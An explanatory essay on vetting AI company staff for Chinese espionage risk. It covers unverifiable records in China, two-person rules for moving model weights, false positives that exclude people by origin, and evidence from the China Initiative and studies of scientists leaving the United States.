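A company in San Francisco can usually confirm a Canadian's degree and past employment with a few requests. In China, the same check may depend on records that the government controls, and an official who wanted to place a spy could arrange for them to look clean. Private investigators there also take risks. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American company that does background checks, and detained five local employees. Two equally honest applicants may therefore get different results if investigators can confirm only one applicant's history.

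Even perfect vetting would not remove every legal limit. ITAR has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so a Chinese specialist in pathogens could pass the strictest vetting and still have to stay out of some of the tests where their expertise is most useful.

### Pressure on relatives abroad

Senators Cotton and Lee objected that China can put pressure on even an honest researcher at the national laboratories, and the same objection applies to AI companies. Asking about relatives in China shows a company who is vulnerable to that pressure, but it doesn't protect them from it. If the company then refuses everyone with close family in China, it comes close to excluding people by nationality again.

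A better defence is to require at least two people to move a model's weights. Suppose ten engineers each independently have a 1 percent chance of giving in to pressure. If any one of them can move the weights alone, the chance that a thief finds enough help is about 10 percent. If it takes any two of them, the chance is about 0.4 percent.

The true benefit would be smaller if an intelligence service recruited two people together, or if the second engineer approved requests without reading them. Microsoft's digital escorts had a similar weakness because they often did not understand the commands they entered. But the rule protects against a blackmailed American as well as a blackmailed Chinese citizen, without the company having to guess which is more likely to give in.

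A two-person rule protects knowledge much less, because a researcher who understands a new training method can explain it from memory with no colleague present. Supporters of a nationality bar have a stronger case for such secrets, since the company can only limit how many people learn the method. It could choose those people by their role in the work, but some of them would probably still have family in China.

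### How vetting can become exclusion by origin

Opponents of exclusion worry instead that employers will use individual checks to reject people of Chinese origin one at a time. This could happen without prejudice, because few employees are spies and even a good test makes mistakes.

Suppose a company vets 2,000 employees, two of whom are real risks, using a check that catches 90 percent of real risks and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The check will flag about 102 people, and on average fewer than two of them will be real risks. If it relies mainly on foreign contacts, most of the other 100 will be immigrants. A manager who removes everyone flagged, to be safe, will have excluded people largely by origin, including some US citizens, whom federal discrimination law protects.

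The Cipher Brief's *America’s Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage*, an opinion article, proposes speeding up the vetting of researchers by having AI systems search for hidden foreign ties and analyse voices for signs of risk. Human reviewers would examine the people the systems flagged. Their review could reduce errors if they were free to disagree with the software, but the article gives no error rates. Voice analysis is a particularly poor basis for vetting, since independent tests of similar lie-detection products have found them little better than chance.

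The closest historical evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department set out to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned failure to disclose ties to China, a subject that vetting questionnaires also cover. MIT Technology Review found in December 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the defendants it had identified were of Chinese heritage.

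Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a naturalised US citizen, in January 2021 over Chinese connections missing from a grant application. They dropped the case a year later, after learning that the Energy Department had not required Chen to disclose them. An AI company could also wrongly accuse an employee of withholding information if its form did not clearly define a "foreign contact".

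In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues used the affiliations listed on papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. By then about two thirds of them went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from about half. But the increase began well before the China Initiative, and the later figures include the pandemic and a period of rising research budgets in China.

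They also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The answers suggest that the programme frightened far more people than it charged, even though anxious people may have been more likely to respond and many who think about leaving stay.

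*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students with others as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Much of this period came before the China Initiative, so the study measures the effect of the wider political climate, including visa policy. If AI researchers react in the same way, most of the people American companies lost to a harsh vetting system would be people who never applied, and they would not appear in counts of resignations.
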